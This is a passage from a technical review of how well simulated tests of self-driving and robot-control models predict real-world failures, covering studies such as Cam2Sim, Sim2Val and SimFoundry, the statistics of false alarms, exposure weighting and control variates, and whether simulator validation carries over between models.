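More realistic images could remove some false alarms. In the scaled-car experiment by Lambertenghi and colleagues, the driving model failed every simulated run in one scenario. It also failed every run of that scenario when a physical vehicle was placed in a virtual environment, so real hardware alone did not fix the problem. Mixed reality, which combines physical driving with virtual objects, matched the physical results best and reproduced real failures.

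For *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) drove a full-size car, a Volkswagen Passat, along a 450-metre residential street in Munich. The driving model Dave-2 steered, while a separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h. They then rebuilt the street, including its parked cars, in the simulator CARLA. Dave-2 received CARLA's ordinary images in one version and more realistic images in the other. The realistic images came from *Gaussian splatting*, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft, coloured blobs fitted to photographs.

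| | Real street | Reconstructed images | Ordinary CARLA images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Share of the route completed | 100% | 100% | 20% to 23% |

The realistic images removed a false alarm that had occurred in every run. But the test used one street with no moving traffic, and the physical car never failed, so the test could not show whether the reconstruction would miss a real failure. Three passes are also weak evidence of safety, since they are consistent with a failure probability as high as 63%.

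The verdicts matched, but the car drove differently with reconstructed images. It was outside the researchers' driving corridor at 67% of recorded positions, by an average of half a metre, whereas the physical car stayed inside it. This deviation did not change the verdict here, but it could on a narrower street.

*RealEngine* (2025), which also used reconstructed scenes, compared the average scores of paths that driving models planned from real sensor data and from simulated versions of the same data. The averages differed by about 1%. This was not a closed-loop test, and similar averages, like similar failure rates, can hide disagreement about individual scenes.

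AlpaSim, another simulator that uses reconstructed scenes, does let the driving model control the car. Its scenes last about 5 or 20 seconds, depending on the dataset. According to *Argus* (2026), the images are faithful only near the path of the original recording, so AlpaSim keeps the car within four metres of that path. It therefore can't fully reproduce some failures, such as a car swerving across several lanes. *Argus* uses 441 AlpaSim scenes to compare driving models. The scores show which model does best in the simulator, but they can't show whether the models would fail in the same scenes on a road.

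### A carmaker's test of failure reproduction

Some companies now simulate driving with a *world model*, a neural network that generates the video a car's cameras would record after each action. *X-World 1.6* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, describes one that produces seven camera views at once. XPeng uses it to recreate known failures. Each simulation starts from a recording of the moments before the failure, and then the driving model takes control.

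XPeng had reviewers compare versions 1.0 and 1.6 of the world model on the same selected cases. Version 1.6 reproduced the failure more faithfully in 19% of cases, about as faithfully in 77.4% and less faithfully in 3.6%. XPeng doesn't give the number of cases, but the smallest number that fits these percentages is 84, with 16 cases better and 3 worse. A split that uneven would be unlikely if the two versions were equally good.

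XPeng points out that the results don't show how often either version reproduces a failure. A case counts as "comparable" whether both versions reproduced the failure well or both did so badly. Even an absolute success rate would be only a form of recall, because every case was chosen because it involved a failure. To find the false-alarm rate, XPeng would also have to simulate cases that the car had handled safely.

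XPeng also compared the driving model's planned path on generated video with its planned path on the corresponding real video. The average distance between the ends of the two paths was 20.9% smaller with version 1.6 than with version 1.0. XPeng doesn't report the distance itself, so the remaining error could be centimetres or metres. XPeng says its road testers noticed better driving after training with the new version, but it reports no quantitative road-test results.

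### Checking simulated failures against recorded data

Kim and colleagues propose checking a simulated failure against old recordings, which is cheaper than driving a car. They built a tool that searches for matching images. The developer describes the situation in a short program, such as "a car 4 to 10 metres ahead, outside a junction", and the tool translates this into mathematical constraints and checks whether each real image's labels satisfy them.

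The researchers tested the tool on 700 labelled images and five situations and compared its results with the images on which three people all agreed.

| Situation | Matches that all three people found | Matches that the tool found |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in a junction | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles crossing a junction | 5 | 7 |
| Driving against traffic, with another vehicle close by | 0 | 2 |
| Two vehicles in each direction | 2 | 2 |
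| Vehicle cutting in from the right | 0 | 0 |

The tool found every image that the people had agreed on. Of its 16 extra pedestrian images, eight were correct matches that the people had missed, and eight were errors caused by wrong labels in the dataset. The experiment supports the search method, but it doesn't test whether failures in simulation also occur on real images, because Kim and colleagues didn't run any perception software on the matches.

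In the table, the dangerous situation of driving against traffic had two matches, and the cut-in had none. This is a practical limit, because simulation is most valuable for rare situations, and developers will find the fewest recordings of those. When there are no matches, Kim and colleagues suggest using that result to decide what data to collect next.

Matches can also lack the feature that caused the failure. In this experiment, the tool compared only the type, position and direction of each object. If the software failed in simulation because of low sun, the tool might return images taken under cloud. The software would then handle those images correctly, and the developer could dismiss a real defect as a false alarm.

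### How rare such comparisons are

Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies on measuring or reducing the reality gap in tests of automated driving. Most of these studies don't report failures.

| What the studies measured | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception | 107 |
| Driving behaviour or path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics | 37 |
| Safety outcomes | 34 |
| Collision rate (within safety outcomes) | 26 |
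| Pass/fail or disengagement rate (within safety outcomes) | 8 |

A study can appear in several rows. The 34 studies with safety outcomes were grouped by what they measured, whether or not they ran the same scenes on a physical vehicle, so they are not 34 comparisons of failures in simulation and reality. Only 50 of the 235 studies compared their results with entirely real reference data from experiments with physical vehicles or hardware.

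The mapping leaves out industry reports and anything without verifiable peer review, so companies may have more evidence than these counts suggest. Its search ended in May 2026, so it also misses the newest work on world models.

Lambertenghi and colleagues call for new benchmarks that pair simulated and physical runs and publish the full table of passes and failures. They want separate rates for false alarms and missed failures, and separate results for routine scenes and for scenes close to the pass/fail limit. Separating the scenes would help with cases like the Lincoln's run at 2.44 metres, which was six centimetres from the limit.

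Publishing the results of every run would be an easy first step. Fremont and colleagues did this for all 23 of their track runs, so a reader can recalculate their results under a different distance rule. Of the 235 studies in the mapping, 188 report no public code, data or other material.

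## From agreement on test scenes to a failure rate on the road

The small car in the study by Stocco and colleagues failed on 72% of its laps because the researchers had corrupted its camera images, so 72% is clearly not its failure rate in normal use. When test scenes look ordinary, it is easier to mistake the failure rate on them for the rate in normal use. DeepHyperion's roads are plausible, but the share of them on which a car fails depends a good deal on how the search picked them.

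The number of failures a search finds is also a poor guide to risk. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix dozens of such faults and barely change the failure rate on the road.

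### Weighting scenes by exposure

To turn results on test scenes into a failure rate, a team has to weight each type of scene by its *exposure*, meaning how common it is in ordinary driving. If wᵢ is the share of ordinary scenes that belong to type i, and pᵢ is the car's failure probability in that type, the chance of failure in a random scene is

θ = Σ wᵢpᵢ.

In this made-up example, the test set has equal numbers of three types of scene.

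| Type of scene | Share of ordinary driving | Failure probability | Contribution to θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine driving | 98.9% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Sharp bend | 1.0% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Pedestrian hesitating in a junction | 0.1% | 40% | 0.04% |

A simple average over the test set gives a failure rate of 13.7%. Weighting by exposure gives 0.06%, more than 200 times lower.

The weighted figure depends heavily on the weights. If hesitating pedestrians make up 0.3% of scenes instead of 0.1%, the failure rate more than doubles. The weights have to come from records of ordinary driving, and they go out of date as cities change their roads. Any type of scene missing from the list gets no weight.

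The tests within each type also have to be typical of that type. A team that deliberately tests harder bends can correct for this with *importance sampling*, which weights each result by how often that bend occurs on the road divided by how often the team picked it. DeepHyperion doesn't provide how often each road was picked, because whether a road stays in the grid depends on how the car drove it. So even someone who knew exactly how common three-turn roads are couldn't calculate their failure rate from the digital siblings results.

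The robotaxi company Zoox has a method that keeps track of these shares. In *Foundation Models for Rapid Autonomy Validation* (2024), Farid, Schleede and colleagues simulated 800,000 short scenes from Zoox's driving logs, covering about 50,000 miles, and found 1,300 collisions. To get a similar answer with fewer runs, they group similar scenes and run more scenes from the groups that a neural network predicts will be difficult. They then scale up the collision count for each group, so three collisions in a tenth of a group's scenes count as 30. Always running the scenes with the highest predicted difficulty found collisions faster, but it skipped 8% of the groups and gave no clear way to estimate the total number of collisions.

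This estimates the collision rate in the simulator. The 1,300 collisions work out at one every 38 miles. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated collisions in their training data were false alarms. Exposure weighting corrects for the choice of scenes, but not for the gap between simulation and reality.

### Precision when failures are rare

Rarer failures also change what a simulated failure means. With prevalence π, recall R and false-alarm rate F, shared failures make up πR of all scenes and false alarms make up (1 − π)F, which gives the earlier formula for precision:

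precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F].

The table applies this to 100,000 scenes and a simulator with a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05.

| | 15% of scenes fail | 0.1% of scenes fail |
|---|---|---|
| Shared failures | 12,000 | 80 |
| False alarms | 4,250 | 4,995 |
| Missed failures | 3,000 | 20 |
| Precision | 74% | 1.6% |
| Share of simulated passes that really fail | 3.6% | 0.02% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, but far fewer of the predicted failures are real. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a team would have to test about 63 predicted failures to find one real one, compared with about 1,000 scenes picked at random. To keep precision at 74%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.03%, or one in every 3,500 safe scenes.

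### When recall and the false-alarm rate change

The calculation assumes that the simulator has the same recall and false-alarm rate on the road as on the test set. This is reasonable if failing scenes are equally easy to recognize as failures in both places, and passing scenes equally easy to recognize as passes, but the difficulty often differs between the two.

Suppose the rule is to stay 2.5 metres from a pedestrian, and the simulator's distances have errors with a standard deviation of half a metre. If the car actually gets as close as 1.5 metres, the simulator will wrongly pass the scene about 2% of the time, compared with about 42% if the closest distance is 2.4 metres. Recall will therefore be higher on a test set full of bad failures than on a road where most failures are narrow. The false-alarm rate will probably also be lower on the road, because in most ordinary scenes the car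 is nowhere near the limit.

Medical researchers call this the *spectrum effect*. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. The test has a recall of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 3% in a study comparing infected hospital patients with patients from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, which includes many borderline cases, its recall falls to 72% and its false-alarm rate rises to 8%. If a doctor's patients have a 10% chance of infection, the first pair of figures gives a precision of 78% and the second gives 50%.

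A test set that mixes very hard roads with empty ones resembles the hospital study, and its results will look too good. A test set of scenes near the pass/fail limit has the opposite bias. The 1.6% precision in the table could therefore be far from the true value. If recall fell to 0.6 on ordinary roads and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.005, precision would be 11%, but the simulator would miss twice as many failures.

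It helps to measure the false-alarm rate and recall separately for each type of scene, because they are more likely to stay the same within a type. The team can then combine the false-alarm rates using the exposure weights. Recall is harder to measure because it requires several real failures in each type of scene.

### What a run of passes proves

If a car has probability p of failing in a random scene, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If it passes all n, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability equals 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

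After 300 passes in a row, the failure probability could still be as high as 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 passes, or about 120 half-days on a track at the pace of Fremont and colleagues. These bounds hold only if the tests are independent and drawn at random from the driving the claim covers, and the software stays the same throughout. In the exposure example, the failure probability in routine driving could still be 0.3% after 1,000 passes there, which is five times the estimated rate for all driving.

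The same bound applies to missed failures. With a prevalence of 0.1%, the simulator in the precision table passes 94,925 scenes, of which 20 really fail. If a team tests 300 of these scenes at random on the reference platform, it has a 94% chance of seeing no failures. It would then know only that fewer than 1% of the simulated passes are wrong, which could still mean about 950 missed failures. Recall could therefore be as low as 8%, even if the team had confirmed all 80 shared failures. To show that recall is at least 50%, the team would need about 3,600 tests without a failure.

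Comparing overall failure rates doesn't avoid this problem. Zhao and colleagues propose certifying a simulator if tests show, at a stated confidence level, that its failure rate is close enough to the real one. In their example, the car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenes (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.3%), which isn't enough to show with 95% confidence that the rates are within two percentage points of each other. They warn that when failures are very rare, a small real sample will usually contain none. A simulator that also produces none would match that sample, but even if the car passes all 500 real scenes, its true failure rate could still be 0.6%.

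### Combining a few real tests with many simulations

Simulation can still make a real-world estimate more precise. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a statistical technique called *control variates*. A team runs n paired tests, then simulates k extra scenes without driving them. If the paired scenes are harder in simulation than the extra ones, they were probably harder than average in reality too, so the team adjusts the real average downwards.

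Write y for a scene's result on the reference platform and x for its result in simulation. The estimate of the real average is

ȳ − b(x̄ − x̄′),

where ȳ and x̄ are averages over the paired scenes, x̄′ is the simulated average over the extra scenes, and b sets the size of the adjustment. If both sets of scenes are random samples of the same driving, x̄ and x̄′ are equal on average, so for any fixed b the adjustment introduces no bias. The simulator can be badly wrong about the failure rate and the estimate will still be right on average.

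With σ_x² and σ_y² for the variances of x and y, and σ_xy for their covariance, the variance of the estimate is

σ_y²/n − 2bσ_xy/n + b²σ_x²(1/n + 1/k).

This is lowest when b = [k/(n + k)] × σ_xy/σ_x². Putting that value back in, and using r² = σ_xy²/(σ_x²σ_y²), gives

variance = (σ_y²/n) × [1 − r² × k/(n + k)].

Without simulation, the variance would be σ_y²/n. The term in square brackets is the share of that variance that remains, and it can't go below 1 − r² however many simulations the team runs. If r² is 0.568 and extra simulations are unlimited, 43.2% of the variance remains, so each paired test is worth 1/0.432, or about 2.3, real tests without simulation. The gain is smaller with fewer extra simulations.

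| Extra simulations per paired test | 1 | 2 | 10 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tests that a paired test is worth | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

Pearson correlation is the right measure for this purpose, even though it ignores errors of scale. A simulator whose values are all a tenth of the true ones works as well as a perfect simulator, because making b ten times larger corrects the error.

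The method needs random samples of the driving in question, but Luo and colleagues acknowledge that real test programmes often favour interesting scenes. Random sampling is also a slow way to find failures. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) use paired results to decide which scene to test next, and found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other search methods. But those scenes are deliberately hard, so the share that fail does not estimate the failure rate on the road.

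### What the Sim2Val experiments paired

The 0.568 comes from an experiment with no physical vehicle. Luo and colleagues tested Sim2Val on three pairs of platforms.

| Cheap platform | Reference platform | What they estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with traffic on fixed paths | Simulation with traffic that reacts | Driving scores and safety measures |
| Simulator built from recorded drives | The same drives on real roads | Distance to the nearest vehicle and to the lane centre |
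| Simulated four-legged robot | Physical four-legged robot | Error in following a commanded velocity |

For scenes at junctions in the first experiment, a combination of four measures from the simulation that used less compute had an r² of 0.568 with the overall driving score in the more compute-intensive one. Results for single measures varied. For scenes near long vehicles, the average distance between the car's path and a reference path had an r of 0.79, and 350 paired tests gave as precise an estimate as 715 tests in the more compute-intensive simulation alone.

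The second experiment is closest to real driving. It used 138 paired scenes at junctions and 781 extra simulations. For the distance to the nearest vehicle, r was 0.995 and the variance fell by 83%, so the 138 pairs were as informative as about 807 real scenes. On curvy roads, with 75 pairs and 423 extra simulations, the variance fell by 70%.

These savings are impressive, but the distances were easy to predict. Each simulation replayed two seconds of the real drive and then ran for eight more. The distance to the nearest vehicle averaged about 10 metres, and the published variance implies a standard deviation of about 12 metres. Much of that variation probably comes from how busy the street was. Even with an r of 0.995, predictions would typically be off by about 1.2 metres, which is enough to confuse a collision with a near miss unless the errors are smaller when vehicles are close. The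 experiment didn't estimate a failure rate, and an average distance can't be converted into one.

With the four-legged robot, r was only 0.07 over 200 paired tests, and simulation reduced the variance by 0.3%. The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded velocity. This raised r to about 0.62, but training used up some of the paired tests, and the variance fell by only about 6%. The paper equates this with 38% more real tests, apparently without counting the tests used for training. Since r was close to zero before the commanded velocity was included, most of the improvement may have come from the velocity rather than the simulator.

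A similar study, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), paired a physical robot arm with a simulated one. It saved just over 25% of real trials when r was 0.72, whereas the variance formula gives a saving of almost half for its 60 pairs and 700 extra simulations. The study didn't tune b to the data, and it used wider confidence intervals that remain valid in small samples. When r was −0.05, it saved nothing. It also tested intervals calculated in the Sim2Val way and found that these can contain the true average less often than they should, especially as the number of extra simulations grows.

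### Why the correlation must be between single outcomes

The r in the variance formula is the correlation between the results of individual paired tests. A correlation between failure probabilities, like the 0.710 in the digital siblings study, is usually much higher, so using it in the formula would greatly overstate the gain.

A simulator can predict which scenes are more dangerous, but not the chance variation between runs of the same scene. Iyanda and Arief (2026), in *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations*, prove a result about power cuts that applies equally to driving:

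r² for single outcomes = r² for failure probabilities × V / [θ(1 − θ)],

where V is the variance of the true failure probabilities across scenes and θ is their average. The first r² on the right compares the simulator's predictions with the true failure probabilities.

The fraction V / [θ(1 − θ)] is the reliability of a single run on the reference platform. It is about 0.053 in the earlier example, where the true probabilities have a mean and standard deviation of 0.05. A simulator with an r² of 0.568 for failure probabilities then has an r² of 0.03 for single outcomes, so each paired test is worth 1.03 real tests instead of 2.3. Even a perfect simulator would raise that value only to 1.06. This limit disappears if the model either always fails or never fails in each scene, because repeated runs of a scene then have the same outcome.

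Running each real scene several times doesn't solve this. Badithela and colleagues averaged five real trials per object, partly because single pass-or-fail trials tend to correlate poorly. In the driving example, five runs per scene would raise a perfect simulator's r² from 0.05 to 0.22. But for the same total number of runs, the final estimate would be exactly as uncertain as before.

### Why rare failures gain less

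When the simulator gives each scene only a pass or a fail, recall and the false-alarm rate determine r². Let a be the share of all scenes in which the simulator predicts a failure, so a = πR + (1 − π)F. Squaring the earlier formula for the r of pass/fail results then gives

r² = π(1 − π)(R − F)² / [a(1 − a)].

The table uses the same recall of 0.8 and false-alarm rate of 0.05 as before, with unlimited extra simulations.

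| Prevalence | Precision | r² | Real tests that a paired test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 74% | 0.53 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 14% | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.01 | 1.01 |

Here the simulator predicts far more failures than occur, which limits r for pass/fail results. Iyanda and Arief show that when failures and false alarms are both very rare, r² is close to recall multiplied by precision. The gain disappears because precision falls sharply, so a simulator with few enough false alarms could keep it. In their experiments with a synthetic power grid, a predictor trained mainly on extreme days kept an r² of at least 0.60 for outages with probabilities from one in a thousand to one in a million. One trained on ordinary days had an r² of 0.34 at one in a thousand and 0.05 at one in ten thousand. A team that wants this gain for driving should therefore train its predictor mainly on dangerous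 scenes, though that may not be enough if driving failures depend on things that nobody records.

Even then, the number of real tests stays large. Estimating a failure probability of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value takes about 400,000 random tests, which would produce about 400 failures. An r² of 0.60 would reduce the number of tests to about 160,000.

With very few failures, the method can make the estimate worse. Iyanda and Arief found this could happen with about two observed outages, because b then depends on a couple of days, and they recommend waiting for about twenty. At a prevalence of 0.1%, twenty failures would take around 20,000 real tests. If none of the paired tests fails, the covariance and b are both zero, and the formula gives a failure rate of zero with no uncertainty. The team should then use the 3/n bound, with n counting only the real tests.

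## Whether agreement for one driving model carries over to another

Paired tests are slow and driving models change often, so developers would like to reuse evidence from one version for the next. How well that evidence carries over depends on the kind of agreement the tests measured.

### Ranking scenes and ranking driving models

A study can correlate simulated and real failure probabilities across scenes for a single driving model, which helps a team decide what to test on a track. It can also average each model's failure probabilities over all scenes and correlate the simulated and real averages across models, which helps the team decide which version to release. A simulator that is good for one of these decisions can be useless for the other.

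In this made-up example, three driving models each drive ten scenes once.

| Driving model | Scenes failed on the reference platform | Scenes failed in simulation | r across scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | −0.11 |
| B | 1 to 3 | 8 to 10 | −0.43 |
| C | 1 to 5 | 6 to 10 | −1.00 |

The three models fail at rates of 10%, 30% and 50% on both platforms, so r across the models is exactly 1. Yet no model fails in the same scene on both platforms. An engineer could use the simulator to choose the safest model, but not to find the bends where that model needs fixing.

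The reverse can also happen. Here each model has a failure probability in three scenes.

| Driving model | True failure probabilities | Average | Simulated failure probabilities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 |

For every model, r across scenes is 1, but r across models is −1, so the most dangerous model ranks as the safest in simulation. This could happen if A had trained only on real images and drove badly on rendered ones, while C had trained on images from the simulator. The simulator's error would then depend on the driving model, and checking one model alone would not reveal this dependence.

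### Mean maximum rank violation

Robotics researchers have studied agreement across models more than driving researchers have. They often report *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), which Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. When a simulator ranks two models in the wrong order, MMRV penalizes it by the difference in their real performance.

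Write Rᵢ for model i's real success rate. If the simulator orders models i and j wrongly, the violation for that pair is |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|, and otherwise it is zero. Each model's score is its largest violation, and MMRV is the average of these scores over all N models:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j).

Zero is best. Suppose three driving models pass 90%, 85% and 60% of real scenes, and two simulators each get one pair wrong.

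| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Rank correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pass rate | 90% | 85% | 60% | | |
| Simulator 1 | 80% | 82% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.033 |
| Simulator 2 | 80% | 50% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.167 |

Simulator 1 swaps A and B, which differ by 0.05 in reality. The largest violation is 0.05 for A and for B, and 0 for C, so MMRV, the mean of the three, is 0.10/3, or about 0.03. Simulator 2 swaps B and C, which differ by 0.25, so its MMRV is 0.50/3, or about 0.17. Rank correlation is the same for both simulators, although a team misled by simulator 1 would lose very little. Pearson correlation differs between them (0.98 and 0.34), but unlike MMRV it also falls when the relationship between simulated and real results is curved.

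A low MMRV may just mean that the models were about equally good, so it has to be read alongside the real success rates. A simulator that ranked these three models exactly backwards would have an MMRV of 0.283. If the models passed 90%, 89% and 88% of real scenes, the same backwards ranking would have an MMRV of only 0.017.

### What the robotics studies found

In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) built simulated copies of real tabletops from video and compared robot-control models in simulation and in reality. They used seven tasks, testing three models on the three hardest and five on the rest, and their protocol called for 25 runs per task. The average r across models was 0.911 and the average MMRV was 0.018. The table shows four of the tasks, with the models in the same order in simulation and in reality.

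| Task | Success on the robot (%) | Success in simulation (%) | r | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put marker in cup | 40, 92, 28, 88, 88 | 40, 88, 28, 88, 80 | 0.995 | 0.008 |
| Clear table | 0, 40, 0, 8, 16 | 12, 36, 0, 28, 28 | 0.810 | 0.016 |
| Stack dishware | 100, 100, 40 | 34, 64, 0 | 0.883 | 0.000 |
| Throw away trash | 20, 48, 0 | 0, 4, 0 | 0.910 | 0.067 |

Simulation and robot results agree strongly on the marker task. The dishware task has a perfect MMRV, but two models that always succeeded on the robot succeeded only 34% and 64% of the time in simulation. For the trash task, the r of 0.910 depends on one successful run out of 75 in simulation. If that run had failed, every simulated success rate would have been zero and r would have been undefined.

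In the trash task, the models with real success rates of 20% and 0% tie at zero in simulation. MMRV's formula uses a strict "less than" comparison, so only the worse model gets a violation, and MMRV is 0.20/3, or 0.067. If the simulator had put the two in the wrong order, both would get a violation and MMRV would be twice as high.

Ranawaka and colleagues ran the same models in PolaRiS, another simulation system, and found an average r more than 0.59 lower. On the task of putting a cup in a bowl, the model that did worst on the robot (68%) did best in PolaRiS (76%), and r was −0.396. Yet *PolaRiS* (2025) reports strong correlation in its own experiments. One likely reason is that its developers gave the models some extra training on the simulator's images, and Ranawaka and colleagues did not. If so, a team that uses the simulator without this training can't count on a strong correlation.

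The correlation also depends on how a team scores the runs. Ranawaka and colleagues restarted some simulated runs with the first steps already done, such as a drawer already open, and compared the results with real-world success on the whole task. This raised the average r on the three hardest tasks from 0.902 to 0.951, probably because the early steps had been so hard in simulation that they hid differences between the models.

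*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* compared three simulators using five vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The comparison covered up to nine tasks under four kinds of disturbance. The table gives r across the five models.

| Simulator | Changed images | Changed layout | Reworded instructions | Unfamiliar objects |
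|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.241 | 0.858 | 0.987 | 0.814 |
| SIMPLER | 0.701 | 0.420 | 0.086 | not tested |
| REALM | 0.672 | 0.865 | 0.722 | 0.882 |

No simulator was best in all conditions. VLA-Arena's ranking of the models matched the real ranking perfectly when the instructions changed, but had a rank correlation of exactly zero with it when the images changed. A driving simulator might rank models well on sharp bends and badly in low sun, so a single r calculated over mixed scenes could hide a serious weakness.

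Extra training in REALM raised the average r across models from 0.785 to 0.878 and halved the MMRV from 0.030 to 0.015. Ten demonstrations per task gave the best results. With twenty, the simulator was worse at showing which disturbances hurt each model most than it was with no extra training. The researchers suspect that the models had begun to memorize the simulated tasks. A driving model retrained on simulator images is also a new model, so a driving team would have to show how its results relate to those of the model that will go on the road.

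Li, Hsu and colleagues built the SIMPLER simulator and tested it in 2024, finding an average r of 0.924 over six models. The average in the 2026 study was 0.402. The later study used newer models and a different physical robot, and added disturbances, so the first result may still be right. But the difference shows that a strong correlation for one group of models is a poor basis for trusting the simulator with another.

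### Why a high r over a handful of models is weak evidence

A simulator that ranks models at random has a one in six chance of ranking three models correctly. With five models the chance falls to one in 120, but the correlation coefficient r is still imprecise. By Fisher's formula, an r of 0.9 over five models has a 95% interval from about 0.09 to 0.99. The formula gives no interval for three models, and an r of 0.91 over three models has a p-value of 0.27. Averaging over seven tasks reduces the uncertainty less than it seems to, because the same few models appear in each task.

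Running more scenes makes each model's average more precise but doesn't add models, so a plot of five driving models still has only five points after a million simulated miles.

The choice of models can also raise r. The six in the 2024 study included one from the beginning of its training, which almost any simulator would rank near the bottom. Suppose four good driving models have real pass rates of 80%, 82%, 84% and 86%, and simulation gives them 86%, 84%, 82% and 80%. Adding an untrained model that fails every test on both platforms raises r from −1 to 0.99. A team choosing between release candidates should leave such models out of the calculation.

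### The argument that validation does not carry over

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue that validating a simulator for one driving policy doesn't guarantee that it is accurate for another. A driving policy is the part of the software that decides how the car should move. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. In the paper, they propose formal safety rules as an alternative to statistical testing.

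In this argument, a policy π has accident probability p in reality and p̂ in simulation, and the simulator has passed validation because the two differ by less than a margin ε, such as 10⁻⁹. The developer then replaces π with π′, which has a 10⁻⁸ probability of doing something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. If π never did this, the simulator could have passed validation without modelling how people react to it. It would then underestimate the accident probability of π′ by ten times the permitted error, even though the validation for π was correct.

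The argument against a guarantee is sound, because tests with π provide information only about situations that π gets into, and a closed-loop test of π′ can reach others. A guarantee therefore needs a further assumption, and there are at least two candidates.

Agreement for one driving model would carry over to another if the simulator were accurate at each step. Suppose that in every situation, whatever the car does, the next simulated state and sensor readings match the real ones except with probability δ. A run of T steps can then go differently only if there is a mismatch at some step, so any driving model's failure probability differs between simulation and the real world by at most Tδ. For a ten-second scene with ten steps a second and a δ of 0.0001, the difference is at most one percentage point. The difficulty is that nobody can check every situation.

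The other is that the new model rarely behaves differently from the old one. If π′ acts exactly like π except in a share η of real runs and a share η̂ of simulated runs, its failure probability can't have changed by more than η in reality or η̂ in simulation. The gap between the platforms is then at most

ε + η + η̂.

A simulator that was off by two percentage points for the old model would be off by at most four for a new one that differs in 1% of runs on each platform. A team can estimate this share of differing runs, η, by feeding the old car's recordings to the new software, since both models would receive the same sensor input until they first act differently. This works for a narrow software fix but not for a retrained neural network, which will steer slightly differently in almost every frame.

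Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call it "rather likely" that the simulator would lack the odd behaviour but give no data, so their argument doesn't show that agreement usually fails to carry over to another driving model. Their margin is also extremely strict. An error of 10⁻⁸ matters to a company claiming a fatality rate of one per billion hours, but it is too small for a team measuring failure rates of around 1% to notice. The same objection applies to road testing. They point out that changing a single line of planning code could introduce a new failure, so billions of miles driven with the old code would have to be driven again.

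Experiments suggest that agreement often partly carries over. In the digital siblings study, r across scenes for the combined simulators was positive for every driving model but ranged from 0.42 to 0.71. Agreement carried over less well in the tests of the small car with images designed to fool it. Chauffeur's simulated failures there were all false alarms, so anyone who had validated that simulator with Dave-2 alone would have been badly misled about Chauffeur.

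Agreement for one model may not carry over to another because models differ in how sensitive they are to a simulator's visual errors. Li, Hsu and colleagues tested robot-control models on picking up a drinks can in simulation. Octo-Base never succeeded when the simulated arm had its original colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time after they adjusted the colours to match the real arm. RT-1-X was less sensitive to the colours. When the researchers wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base was again more affected. The simulation had therefore exposed a real weakness in Octo-Base, but a small error in the simulated colours could still have ruined the results for one model while barely affecting those for another.

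### What to recheck after a change

The amount of new physical testing depends on what has changed.

| Change | What could break the agreement | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained driving model | Sensitivity to flaws in the images that the old model ignored | Paired tests, with new runs on both platforms |
| More assertive driving style | Simulated people and cars that react unrealistically at close range | Recorded reactions of real road users, then paired tests |
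| New or moved camera | Rendered images that no longer match the real ones | Real and rendered images of the same places, then paired tests |
| New brakes, tyres or steering | Wrong response to commands | Identical commands on both platforms, then paired tests |
| New simulator version | Old thresholds, recall and false-alarm rates | Simulated runs only |

The case in the last row needs by far the least retesting. If the car and the driving model stay the same, the old track results are still valid, and the team only has to rerun the simulated half of each pair. If the driving model changes, both the track and simulation results are out of date. It is worth storing the exact software and settings used in every track run so that the team can reuse the results when only the simulator changes.

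An upgrade that makes a simulator's images more realistic still needs this check. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that reducing one difference from reality doesn't by itself show that simulated and physical tests give the same verdicts.

When the driving model changes, a team with little track time could start with scenes where the old and new versions get different results in simulation. Running those scenes on the track tests whether the claimed improvement is real. The team also needs some scenes picked at random from the simulated passes, because a new failure that the simulator misses won't show up as a difference between the versions.

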